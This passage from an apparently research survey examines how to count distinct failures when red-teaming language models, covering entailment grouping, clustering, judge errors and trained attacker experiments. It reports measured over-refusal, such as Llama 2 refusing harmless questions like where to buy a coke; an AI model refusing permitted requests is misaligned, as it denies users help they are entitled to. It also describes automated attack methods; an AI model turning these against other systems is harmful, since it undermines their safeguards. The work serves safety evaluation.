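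A threshold also can't be carried over from one embedding model to another, because a distance of 0.3 may separate near-copies in one and unrelated texts in the other. Researchers can have people label a sample of response pairs as the same failure or different ones, then choose the threshold that best reproduces those labels. Plotting the number of distinct failures over a range of thresholds shows how much the result depends on that choice.

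### Grouping by meaning

Another approach groups responses by entailment instead of distance. Two responses belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) developed this method to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. The paper samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups, which it calls semantic entropy.

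The procedure compares each answer in turn with one member of each existing group. A smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, takes both answers and the question as input and checks whether each answer entails the other. If both do, the new answer joins that group; if it matches no group, it starts a new one. The question matters because "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?"

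In Kuhn and colleagues' worked example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94, or an effective number of about 2.6. Merging the first two gives an entropy of 0.33, or an effective number of about 1.4. The calculation uses the model's own probabilities, which a red-teamer often can't see. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a discrete version, which uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead, performed similarly. The exponential of this discrete entropy is the effective number defined above.

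The method doesn't need k or a distance threshold, and it handles short leaks well. "The butler did it" and "The murderer was the butler" entail each other. Changing "butler" to "gardener" in one of them breaks the entailment, even though it may barely move the embedding. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the entailment model's judgements were 92.7 per cent accurate on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another.

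Farquhar and colleagues mainly tested sentence-length answers to factual questions, averaging 96 characters, whereas harmful responses can run to several paragraphs. They warn that longer passages "might only agree partially". Suppose two sets of instructions have ten steps each and share nine. Neither set entails the other, so the method counts two failures. If each of a hundred long responses contains a detail that the others lack, the method counts a hundred failures.

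Even short answers can split this way. One of Farquhar and colleagues' questions asked when a television service was launched. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. A longer harmful response that includes everything in a shorter one would be separated from it in the same way.

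A more lenient test of sameness creates a different problem, because the number of failures counted can then depend on the order of the responses. Comparing each new response with only one member of a group is safe if sameness is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Strict equivalence of meaning is transitive, but "mostly the same" is not. Suppose a lenient judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the procedure starts with B, all three join one group. If it starts with A, B joins A's group and C is counted as a second failure.

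Two features of red-teaming complicate the method further. Instructions, insults and threats are not always true or false, so entailment between them is poorly defined. The responses also come from different prompts, while the original method compares answers to one question. It helps to treat the underlying harmful request, such as "reveal the ending of film A", as the shared question, but this leaves out information that appears only in one attack prompt.

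For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues divide the text into smaller claims. They took 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and had a language model write questions that each claim might answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and sorted these and the original claim into groups. This shows whether the model is consistent about each fact. The method doesn't group whole biographies, so it would need to be adapted for red-teaming.

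A researcher can divide each harmful response into claims or steps, group the equivalent ones across all responses, and count the groups. A response that names the killer and reveals the detective's death then counts toward two failures instead of being forced into one group. To group whole responses instead, a researcher can measure how much of their content overlaps. Two ten-step responses that share nine steps contain eleven different steps, so their overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. The researcher must still choose a threshold for how much overlap puts two responses in the same group. Entailment therefore suits short claims or one-line summaries better than complete harmful responses.

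### Estimated faults in image classifiers

Researchers who test image classifiers have faced a similar counting problem. Their counterpart to the attack success rate is the misprediction rate, the share of test images that the classifier labels wrongly. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, call this rate misleading because many mistakes result from the same problem in the model. A set of test images can score highly by triggering one problem repeatedly, yet expose fewer problems than a set that produces fewer mistakes. They argue that testers of ordinary software try to find as many distinct faults as possible, rather than as many failed tests.

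A neural network has no faulty line of code to point to, so they estimate faults by clustering mispredicted images. An established image model, VGG-16, describes each image with 512 numbers. They add two more, for the correct label and the label the classifier gave. A method called UMAP then compresses the 514 numbers into fewer dimensions, and HDBSCAN forms the clusters. They chose HDBSCAN partly because it can find clusters of any shape, whereas they say k-means and hierarchical clustering assume convex ones. (For hierarchical methods this depends on the linkage, since single linkage can follow a chain of any shape.)

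Aghababaeyan and colleagues applied this to six combinations of classifier and dataset, trying more than 500 settings for each. They chose among the settings using silhouette scores, visual inspection and a second score designed for density-based clusters. They estimated between 85 and 187 faults for each combination. For one classifier of handwritten digits, 9,270 mispredicted images formed 85 clusters. They dropped the 3 to 9 per cent of mispredicted test images that belonged to no cluster. They acknowledge that this underestimates the number of faults, but consider it acceptable because frequent faults matter more in their setting. That reasoning is weaker for red-teaming, where a rare response may be more dangerous than many common ones.

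To check the clusters, they retrained two of the classifiers on the original training images plus 85 per cent of one cluster, then tested each on the remaining 15 per cent and on the other clusters. They repeated this five times for each of the ten largest clusters. Accuracy on all these images was zero before retraining, since the classifiers had misclassified every one.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out images from the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
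|---|---|---|
| 12-layer ConvNet | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The difference is good evidence that the clusters capture something about the causes of the mistakes. The other clusters may have improved because the clusters share causes, or because further training corrects some borderline mistakes whatever images the researchers add. Retraining on the original images alone would help separate these explanations.

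The researchers also tested whether more diverse test sets find more faults. For each combination and each of five set sizes, they drew 60 random sets of images, scored the diversity of each set, and counted the fault clusters it covered. Geometric diversity, which measures the volume spanned by the images' feature vectors, correlated significantly and positively with the number of faults in all 30 configurations. A measure based on standard deviation did so in only ten. Like mean pairwise distance, that measure can give two tight groups that are far apart a higher score than an even spread.

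These correlations were modest, ranging from 0.26 to 0.39 for the two classifiers of handwritten digits. The diversity scores and the fault clusters both used VGG-16 features, which alone could create some correlation. In a partial check, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images, including those classified correctly, and found no significant positive correlation between the number of these clusters in a set and the number of faults.

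Geometric diversity would need changes before it could measure the diversity of harmful responses. It is zero whenever a set contains two identical items, so duplicates are deleted before it is computed. But in a set of harmful responses, the duplicates are part of what the researcher wants to measure.

A larger difference is that Aghababaeyan and colleagues cluster inputs, and only two of the 514 numbers describe labels. The closest equivalent in red-teaming would be to cluster successful attack prompts, with a harm category added to each. Their work is a precedent for counting distinct failures instead of successful attacks, but it doesn't show that varied prompts lead to varied responses.

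*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) defines a fault type as a pair of correct and predicted labels, such as a 7 mistaken for a 1, so a classifier with ten classes can have at most 10 × 9 = 90 fault types. This rule is simple and easy to reproduce, but it counts every 7 mistaken for a 1 as the same fault type, whatever the cause. Counting harmful responses by a fixed list of harm categories has the same limits.

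Their results also show why the number of mistakes is a poor guide to how varied the mistakes are. In one comparison on handwritten digits, their method for choosing test images had a fault detection rate of 0.95, against 0.18 for a method that favours images unlike the training data. But its coverage of fault types was only 0.39, against 0.95 for the other method. The exact figures may be unreliable, because some reported coverage values exceed 1 even though coverage is meant to be a proportion of a theoretical maximum.

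### Checking the groups

A clustering algorithm can produce neat groups that correspond poorly to distinct failures, so a count of failures based on them needs evidence from outside the algorithm, such as human judgement. At least two people can read a sample of response pairs and use a written rule to decide whether each pair shows the same failure. How often they agree suggests how clear the rule is, and therefore how well an algorithm could be expected to follow it.

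Simple accuracy can overstate how well the algorithm performs. With 100 equally large groups, about 99 per cent of random pairs belong to different groups, so a program that always answers "different" is about 99 per cent accurate. It is more informative to report two measures separately. Recall is the share of pairs people judge to be the same that the algorithm groups together, and precision is the share of pairs the algorithm groups together that people judge to be the same. The sample should include plenty of pairs near the threshold, where mistakes are most likely.

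The groups should also stay about the same when the embedding model changes or the threshold changes slightly. Checking this requires comparing the groups' members, since different groupings can have the same counts. For example, one embedding model might group six responses as AB, CD and EF, and another as AC, BE and DF. Both give three groups and an effective number of 3, but no pair is together in both. The adjusted Rand index detects this disagreement by comparing which pairs are together in each grouping. It equals 1 for identical groupings and averages about 0 for random ones, and here it is −0.25.

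In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) plotted embeddings of responses to several prompts and found that unsafe responses mostly formed compact clusters apart from the safe ones, with some overlap. This is evidence that embeddings separate harmful responses from refusals, but an embedding model could do that and still fail to separate one harmful response from another.

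The most demanding check is whether repairing some members of a group repairs the rest. Following Aghababaeyan and colleagues, a researcher would train the target model to refuse most of the prompts behind one group, then test it on the remaining prompts from that group and on other groups. The held-out prompts need different wording from the training prompts, or the model may pass by recognising familiar phrases. The model also needs testing on harmless requests, because refusing everything would make every group appear repaired. If training on one group repairs another, the two probably share a weakness, even if their responses look different. The cross-attack tests in *Active Attacks* use similar retraining but compare whole attackers instead of groups of responses.

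Some indirect evidence suggests that repairing one failure doesn't always repair others. Hajra and colleagues trained models on unsafe responses collected by three sampling methods. After training on the most varied collection, the attack success rate was 24 per cent, compared with 36 and 41 per cent for the other two. If repairing any one failure repaired all the others, the variety of the training responses should have made little difference. But the collections may also have differed in other ways, and the experiment didn't test individual groups.

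Retraining the target model for every group takes a lot of computation, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran their check on only two classifiers. They tested only the ten largest clusters because some clusters were too small. A failure seen only once can't be divided into training and test examples, so the attacker would first have to find more prompts that produce it.

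## Stock refusals and stock openings

Language models reuse wording across unrelated prompts. A model may, for example, open every refusal with the same apology or put the same warning before all its advice. An embedding represents the whole response, so stock wording can make the embeddings of unrelated responses more similar and several different failures look like one. Some judges also label harmless responses as harmful because of stock wording, which adds them to the set of harmful responses.

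### How reused wording distorts the scores

Refusals are often easy to recognise from their wording alone. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), a simple statistical model based on words and short phrases identified refusals with 90.6 per cent accuracy. Expressions such as "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model" were strong signs of a refusal. Training data may partly explain this, since *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that most refusals in a sample from one safety-training dataset follow the same pattern of a refusal phrase and then a reason.

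Some models' refusals are more uniform than others'. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested chat models on 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones. When GPT-4 refused outright, it nearly always wrote something like "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", while other models' refusals were often long and varied.

Including failed attacks biases the diversity score as well as adding noise. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, and the other 80 produce refusals that are 0.05 apart from each other in cosine distance and 0.80 from each harmful response.

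| Harmful responses | Mean distance, harmful only | Mean distance, all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Varied (0.60 apart) | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Near-copies (0.05 apart) | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The score for all 100 responses is almost the same whether the target model has many kinds of failure or only one. If only five attacks succeed, the score falls to about 0.12 in both cases, so it mainly reflects the attack success rate.

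A shared opening has a similar effect on responses that are all harmful. Suppose each embedding is 0.8 times the direction of the opening plus 0.6 times the direction of the substance, and these directions are unrelated. Two responses with the same opening and unrelated substance have a cosine distance of 0.36, compared with 0.64 for two responses with unrelated openings and the same substance. If the cinema's chatbot names the butler once in a sea shanty and once in a mock police report, those two responses may be farther apart than two leaks of different information that begin with the same disclaimer.

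The start of a text may also affect its embedding more than its length suggests. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compares embeddings of whole texts with embeddings of their parts. For one OpenAI embedding model, similarity to the whole text was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. Most of the models tested showed the same tendency. Opening paragraphs often summarise what follows, which could explain some of the difference.

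Attackers can add to the uniformity as well: according to *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025), attacks aimed at a fixed opening yielded more uniform responses.

Stock wording isn't always common enough to matter. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) found that refusal phrases opened at most 5.1 per cent of the safe responses and 2.0 per cent of the unsafe ones in test data from three safety datasets. Removing them barely changed the results. Researchers can check for stock openings by calculating the share of responses that begin with the most common five-word opening. *Loyal Agents* (2026) applies this test to generated user queries and reports a share of at most 3.6 per cent.

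### The Llama-2-7b-chat result

The four polite objections from Hong and colleagues' test of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, show how these problems can combine. The paper reports 196 prompts that elicited toxic responses from the model. The four responses printed in the main text share a template built around "However, I must point out" or "However, I must respectfully point out".

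| Subject of the prompt | Objection in the response | Probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming a doctor | The user is a language model and can't become one | 94% |
| The life of a Chinese cook | A cook has no personal life or experiences | 88% |
| What a child can do for a parent | Children can't provide any support | 85% |
| Playing college football | College football isn't a real or possible activity | 51% |

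The claim about the cook comes closest to an insult, and a reader could reasonably find it demeaning. The others look more like mistaken refusals, in which the model treats an ordinary question as nonsense.

The paper's appendix prints eleven more examples, one of which repeats the question about children and parents. Of the fourteen distinct responses, eleven thank the user and ten contain the phrase "However, I must". Two of the others apologise, then state that the question doesn't make sense. Five of the fourteen (36 per cent) share the most common five-word opening, and nine begin with "Thank you for asking".

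The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each question, probably explains much of this. It tells the model to explain itself if a question "does not make any sense, or is not factually coherent", and ten of the fourteen responses use nearly these words. The objection is reasonable for some prompts that are incoherent, such as one about Spain's best men in a ten-minute video, but wrong for others that are clear.

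The high scores are harder to explain. The toxicity classifier was trained on ToxiGen, a dataset that includes hateful statements about demographic groups. Many of the responses deny that a group can do something, and such a sentence may resemble a hateful generalisation even when it is about animals. Five of the fourteen prompts concern cats or dogs, and the highest score, 99 per cent, went to a response claiming that cats can't be friends with humans. This explanation would also fit the low score for the football response, which is about an activity rather than a group, but the examples are too few to test it.

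Other evidence points towards errors by the judge. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that a hate speech classifier of the same type, RoBERTa, gave high scores to attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat that didn't elicit toxic responses. Switching to Llama Guard, a model built for safety classification, reduced the problem. An attacker rewarded by a classifier gains as much from the classifier's mistakes as from the target model's real failures, so training can steer it towards those mistakes.

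Hong and colleagues compared a RoBERTa classifier with GPT-4, but they used responses from Dolly-v2-7B and a different version of the classifier. They report a precision of 0.71, meaning that GPT-4 agreed with 71 per cent of the classifier's toxic verdicts, but the percentages in their table of agreements and disagreements give 0.53. Neither figure applies to Llama-2-7b-chat, because its responses are very different.

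They also asked 16 people to elicit toxic responses from Llama-2-7b-chat, and nobody got one that scored above 50 per cent. They take this as a sign that automated attackers find failures that people overlook. One would also expect this result if people were trying to elicit abuse while the classifier gave its high scores to muddled objections.

False positives matter more when the success rate is low. If this run generated 40,000 prompts, like the other runs with the same set-up, its 196 successes are about 0.5 per cent of the total. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 200 would produce about that many successes even if the model never wrote anything toxic.

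The printed examples are only a selection, and some of the 196 responses may be plainly toxic. But the paper's evidence doesn't show that all 196 are harmful, let alone that they are 196 distinct failures. A person could read all of them in an afternoon, which would answer both questions better than any diversity score.

### Judging, filtering and masking

To limit these distortions, a researcher can judge the complete responses, remove refusals and false positives, strip or mask the stock wording, and embed what remains, in that order. Judging has to come first because removing words can change what a response means. If the chatbot writes "I can't tell you whether the butler did it", stripping the refusal phrase may leave "the butler did it", which a judge would count as a leak.

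#### Judging

Recent tests of judges have produced very different results. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a language model judged 624 responses, and one of the researchers labelled the same responses without seeing its verdicts. The judge wrongly flagged 6 of the 258 safe responses (2.3 per cent) and missed 3 of the 366 harmful ones (0.8 per cent). In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses to attacks, and four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of those responses.

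The choice of responses explains at least part of this gap. The second test included only responses that another automated judge had already called harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, and judges may still do better than chance across everything a target model writes. But the difficult cases matter most for diversity scores, which use only the responses that a judge has accepted.

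Even the better judge would cause problems when real successes are rare. At a false positive rate of 2.3 per cent, it would flag about 930 of 40,000 harmless responses. For example, *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines an attack that can draw up to 10,000 responses per request. On one model, this attack appeared to have the highest success rate of those compared, but it had the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

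They recommend collecting several responses that the judge accepts for each request, because at least one is then more likely to be truly harmful. This makes the success rate more reliable but helps less with the diversity score, which uses every accepted response and so requires each one to be truly harmful. Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because on some requests the judges in this study agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

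Stock openings can cause false positives. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested judges on responses that agree to a harmful request but provide nothing useful. One judge gave these empty affirmations an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, although its instructions explicitly described such responses as harmless. Empty affirmations are likely to resemble one another, so clustering could make them look like a large, distinct failure.

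#### Removing refusals and false positives

Keyword filters can remove refusals with little computation. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compiled refusal phrases for each model, checked them by hand, and used them to classify about 72 per cent of responses as full refusals. A language model classified the rest. Without such checks, a filter can miss many refusals that use unusual wording. The filter used in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) missed most of the softer refusals, in which a model deflects the request without explicitly refusing.

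Keyword filters also mishandle partial compliance, in which a model objects to a request but still supplies some or all of what the attacker wanted. The response "I can't give away endings, but the butler did it" contains a standard refusal phrase and reveals the ending, so deleting it would remove a real failure. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) notes that models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or do the reverse, and therefore classifies responses by whether they carry out the request.

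*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) applies two useful rules to such cases. A disclaimer followed by the harmful content counts as compliance. A response that stays on the topic but leaves out the usable details counts as a refusal. Someone still has to decide which details are usable. For example, if the chatbot writes "I can't name the killer, but look closely at who serves the drinks", only some readers will work out the ending.

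Partial compliance is also hard for language models to classify. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), the first refusal judge wrongly flagged partial refusals and refusals followed by general information on the topic, so the researchers rewrote its instructions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that two judges agreed much more often on borderline responses when they had to choose between safe and unsafe than when they had three categories. However, using only two labels hides which responses were borderline.

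*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* uses a judge that labels separately whether a response declines and whether it provides useful harmful content, which is more informative than combining the two. A response that does both partially complies. For the harmful-content label, the judge's agreement with a human across 185 responses was a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

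The researcher can then calculate response diversity with and without the partial cases. If the results differ greatly, the apparent variety depends on a disputed definition of harm. The five-point scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would allow a similar comparison, because partial compliance has its own level, which is the lowest level counted as harmful.

Embeddings are a poor shortcut for this filtering. Kadadekar scored responses by how similar their embeddings were to the average safe embedding. On two datasets with human labels, a random safe response scored higher than a random unsafe one between 46 and 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. His comparisons controlled for the prompt, and safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt have similar embeddings because they share a topic. Using the difference between the average safe and average unsafe embeddings raised the figure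 to between 59 and 74 per cent, still too low to replace a judge.

#### Masking the stock wording

The next step is to find the stock wording in the responses that remain. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has precise rules for locating a refusal. A language model copies 4 to 12 consecutive words from the response, starting where the refusal starts, even mid-sentence. In "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews", the copied words start at "but". The rules exclude statements that only call something illegal or harmful, so a researcher who also wants to mask warnings needs additional rules.

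Another approach is to mask any long phrase that occurs in many responses, but this can delete the repetition that the researcher is trying to measure. If 500 prompts all elicit the same sentence revealing the butler's guilt, this rule will remove it as stock wording. The responses will then look varied because only their framing is left. A list of stock phrases should therefore come from the target model's responses to harmless prompts, which will often include "Thank you for asking" but should not reveal the butler's guilt.

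Stripping deletes the stock wording, while masking replaces it with a neutral marker. A marker preserves the sentence structure, but the same marker in every response may make the embeddings more similar again. Stripping avoids this, though it can leave a fragment too short to embed well.

Masking can also remove evidence of a common cause. Without their polite openings, the Llama-2-7b-chat responses make separate claims about cooks, children and football, and their embeddings would probably lie further apart. But the responses probably share one weakness, a tendency to apply the instruction about nonsensical questions too widely. Researchers can report the diversity score both before and after masking to show how much of the similarity came from the template.

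A list of stock phrases doesn't cover wording that the model uses only once, so the final embeddings may still reflect varied framing, such as the sea shanty and the police report. One-line summaries of the harmful content handle this better if they are specific enough. The repeated responses that form the sampling baseline need the same treatment, whichever method the researcher chooses.

### When refusals are the finding

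Developers usually want the target model to refuse harmful requests, so a large cluster of such refusals is evidence that its safeguards work. Refusing a harmless question is a failure, but a different kind from producing harmful text. A red-teaming project that covers both failures should measure them separately.

Needless refusals can be very common. Röttger and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using its original system prompt, fully refused 38 per cent of their harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6 per cent. When they asked where to buy a can of coke, the reply began with an offer to help, then continued "However, I must point out" and described the request as harmful and illegal. The smaller model in Hong and colleagues' experiment used the same phrase to dismiss questions as nonsense. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), the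 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 needlessly refused 61 per cent of prompts in a task about offensiveness when the wording didn't press for an answer.

The similarity of such refusals can point to a shared cause. When Röttger and colleagues removed the Llama 2 system prompt, full refusals fell from 38 to 14 per cent and partial refusals from 21.6 to 15.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the system prompt caused many of the needless refusals. The remaining refusals must have other causes, such as the model's safety training. Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after criticism that included an early version of Röttger and colleagues' paper.

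The wording of refusals may reveal little about which harmless questions a model refuses. GPT-4 refused in nearly the same words each time, so clustering its responses would produce only one group. But it fully refused 52 per cent of the questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number, and none in seven of the other nine categories. Developers therefore have to group the prompts to find out which needless refusals to fix.

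## Experiments on whether varied prompts reach varied harms

Several experiments suggest that varied prompts often don't lead to varied kinds of harm, although they do seem to make responses somewhat more varied. Embedding and clustering the responses may therefore add information that prompt diversity doesn't provide. Few of these experiments measure harmful responses on their own, so much of the evidence is indirect.

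### Varied wording, the same kind of harm

The attackers in *Active Attacks* are versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. They write prompts of at most 20 tokens, and the target model answers in at most 30. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, estimates the probability of harm from the prompt and response together. An attempt succeeds if that probability exceeds 0.5.

Six sample prompts from the GFlowNet attacker all ask how to find where someone is or lives, such as a neighbour, a friend or a person in the United States. Llama Guard 2 classifies all six under privacy. Another attacker received extra reward for prompts that differed from its earlier ones, but its six samples all ask for a vulnerability in a network or network service, and all are classified as non-violent crime. Prompts from both attackers had a relatively high mean cosine distance, so the usual embedding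 measure did not show that each attacker's samples fell into a single harm category.

The paper therefore adds categorical distance, the share of prompt pairs whose category labels differ. The 12 possible labels are Llama Guard 2's 11 harm categories and "non-toxic". For a large set of prompts, categorical distance is almost exactly the Gini–Simpson index of the labels, so an attacker that reaches every category still scores low if most of its prompts fall into one.

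The paper doesn't make it entirely clear whether the labels depend on the responses. In the appendix's description, the classifier labels the prompt and the response plays no role. But the same classifier judges prompt–response pairs elsewhere in the experiment, and its category definitions describe what responses do. One sample prompt, a question about treating tetanus, is labeled "specialized advice" although it seems harmless on its own. If the labels come from the prompts alone, the score would have been the same even if the target model had given every prompt the same answer.

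*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) separates harm from attack style more clearly. Llama Guard 3 assigns one of 14 harm categories based on the prompt and response together, while a second model assigns one of 11 attack styles, such as slang or role play, based on the prompt alone. This gives a grid of 154 cells, and the researchers store the prompt that produced the most toxic response in each cell. They report a 27.63 per cent improvement over earlier methods in coverage, the share of cells that contain a prompt.

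Coverage still combines the variety of prompts with the variety of harms. An attacker that reached one harm category in all 11 styles would fill 11 cells, nearly as many as the 14 filled by an attacker that reached all 14 categories in one style. Reporting the number of categories reached as a separate figure would give more information about the harms.

### What the sample responses add

*Active Attacks* also prints the start of each response, which shows how categories can both hide and exaggerate differences. Four of the six responses to the GFlowNet attacker's privacy prompts open with "There are several research methods". The first method differs each time: asking the person directly, an email address, social media or GPS tracking. These responses would count as one kind of failure if grouped by a category label, but as four if grouped by the method given. The 30-token limit cuts the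 lists off, so a reader can't tell whether they go on to recommend the same methods.

The six samples from the paper's own attacker fall into six different categories. However, three of the responses contain "It is not wrong" and answer prompts that begin "Is it wrong to". These responses concern wanting to hurt people, disliking someone of a different race, and a sexual fetish, which Llama Guard 2 classifies as violent crimes, hate and sexual content respectively. All three may come from one weakness, a tendency to reassure anybody who asks whether a feeling is wrong.

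The tetanus question accounts for another of the six categories. The response recommends an antitoxin, which is a standard part of treatment, so many readers would not call it harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied judges from them to identical responses. The judges could disagree about the same response, partly because some count anything that isn't a refusal as a success, while others count only output that could plausibly cause harm. A judge of the second kind would probably reject the tetanus answer, which would remove one category from the attacker's apparent range.

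These samples are too few to show how often either problem occurs, but they show that a set of responses can span six categories without containing six unrelated failures.

### Training against one attacker, testing with another

*Active Attacks* compares six attackers in a retraining experiment that uses neither categories nor embeddings. Two attackers imitate example attacks, and the other four, which include the GFlowNet attacker and the paper's own, learn by reinforcement learning. Each supplies 1,024 prompts. The researchers instruct the target model to refuse each prompt, then train it to give those refusals without the instruction. All six attackers then try to break the retrained model. The experiment covers four target models, with three runs each.

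This amounts to a functional test of sameness. Two sets of attacks are alike to the extent that training a model to block one also blocks the other. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded:

| Target model | *Active Attacks* prompts, after training on GFlowNet prompts | GFlowNet prompts, after training on *Active Attacks* prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 31.28% | 0.07% |
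| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.80% | 0.00% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.32% | 0.26% |
| Average | 28.14% | 0.24% |

The GFlowNet prompts missed something on every model, but the size of the gap is less certain. The paper's headline claim of a more than 400-fold gain comes from dividing 31.28 per cent by 0.07 per cent, both results for the Qwen model. The averages give a ratio of about 117, and the Llama ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. Results varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of about 26 percentage points for the 31.28 per cent figure and 37 for the corresponding Gemma figure.

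Ranking the two attackers by attack success rate would have reversed their order. Before any retraining, about 97 per cent of the GFlowNet prompts succeeded on average, compared with 89 per cent of those from *Active Attacks*, even though the GFlowNet attacker was less useful for finding what else needed fixing.

Models trained on the *Active Attacks* prompts blocked an average of 99.71 per cent of attacks across all six attackers, and those trained on the GFlowNet prompts blocked 91.00 per cent. These averages slightly overstate how well both methods work because they include the two imitating attackers, whose prompts failed about 98 per cent of the time even before retraining. Without those two, the averages are about 99.7 and 86.7 per cent.

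The advantage also held for other models. The researchers used prompts collected against the small Qwen model to retrain nine others, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Models trained on the *Active Attacks* prompts blocked at least 97 per cent of attacks, while those trained on the GFlowNet prompts blocked from 56 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

The way *Active Attacks* collects its prompts may explain part of the result. During the search, it repeatedly retrains the target model to refuse the prompts found so far, then starts a new attacker against the retrained model. Many of the collected prompts have therefore already succeeded against a model with similar safety training. This is a sensible way to find new weaknesses, but it gives the attacker an advantage in a test that uses nearly the same kind of retraining.

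Broad refusal is another possible explanation, because a model that refused almost any question about networks, addresses or prejudice would also block many attacks. The paper reports that retraining barely changed the Qwen model's performance on six general benchmarks, which rules out severe damage. But none of the six measures needless refusals, as *XSTest* does with harmless questions.

Even a perfect version of this test would not measure how much the harmful responses vary in content. The researchers train the model on pairs of prompts and refusals, and use the harmful responses only for the judge's verdicts. If one attacker gets the cinema's chatbot to name the butler using only verse, and another does so using verse, French and computer code, the test would correctly show that the second covers more weaknesses, even though both elicited the same leak.

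### Embedding prompts and responses together

*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes the response in its measure of diversity. It feeds each prompt–response pair to LLaMA-Guard-3-1B, a small safety classifier, and uses the classifier's internal representation as an embedding of the harmful topic. Each successful attack is scored as one minus the average cosine similarity between its embedding and its k nearest neighbours, and topic diversity is the mean of these scores. Sentence diversity uses the same formula with an ordinary embedding of the prompt. Neither measure is on the same scale as mean pairwise distance.

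To validate the measure, Ding and colleagues built sets of prompts from JailbreakV-28K, a public collection of attacks. Some sets put many harmful topics into one template, and others used many templates for one topic. The scores below are multiplied by 100, so 49.69 means 0.4969. DuoGuard is another safety classifier they tried as the source of topic embeddings.

| Set of prompts | Sentence diversity | Topic diversity, LLaMA-Guard | Topic diversity, DuoGuard |
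|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1, many topics | 20.88 | 15.24 | 14.70 |
| Template 2, many topics | 27.15 | 15.18 | 12.09 |
| Template 3, many topics | 23.54 | 10.85 | 11.24 |
| Many templates, economic harm | 49.69 | 5.27 | 16.56 |
| Many templates, health advice | 25.71 | 2.64 | 13.90 |
| Many templates, malware | 48.61 | 3.12 | 9.85 |

Sentence diversity and LLaMA-Guard's topic diversity put the first template and the economic harm set in opposite orders. An attacker rewarded for sentence diversity could therefore score well by rewording a single harmful request.

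The result depends on the classifier. Pairing each of the three many-topic sets with each of the three single-topic sets gives nine comparisons, and the many-topic set should score higher in every one. It does in all nine with LLaMA-Guard, in six with a third classifier, Qwen3Guard, in four with DuoGuard and in one with sentence diversity. DuoGuard ranks the economic harm set above all three many-topic sets. Ding and colleagues chose LLaMA-Guard partly because it did best here, so its nine out of nine is not independent confirmation. They don't state whether the validation embeddings included responses or only the prompts.

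*CoFiBreak* reports nearly the opposite for ordinary embeddings. Similarity between prompts depended mostly on harmful intent, and less on strategy or framing. The two findings may be compatible. When a long template surrounds a short harmful request, most of the embedded text is template, whereas in a short prompt the request takes up more of the text. The embedding models also differ. A researcher can't assume that sentence diversity tracks the harmful topic, or that it is unaffected by it.

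Ding and colleagues then compared attackers on GPT-4o. The first attacker in the table earned rewards only for eliciting toxic responses. CALM also earned rewards for varied wording and for exploring unfamiliar tokens. RedTopic, their own attacker, also earned rewards for topic diversity.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Sentence diversity | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity reward only | 37.65% | 28.09 | 2.09 |
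| CALM | 82.70% | 45.99 | 1.07 |
| RedTopic | 23.60% | 51.62 | 13.89 |

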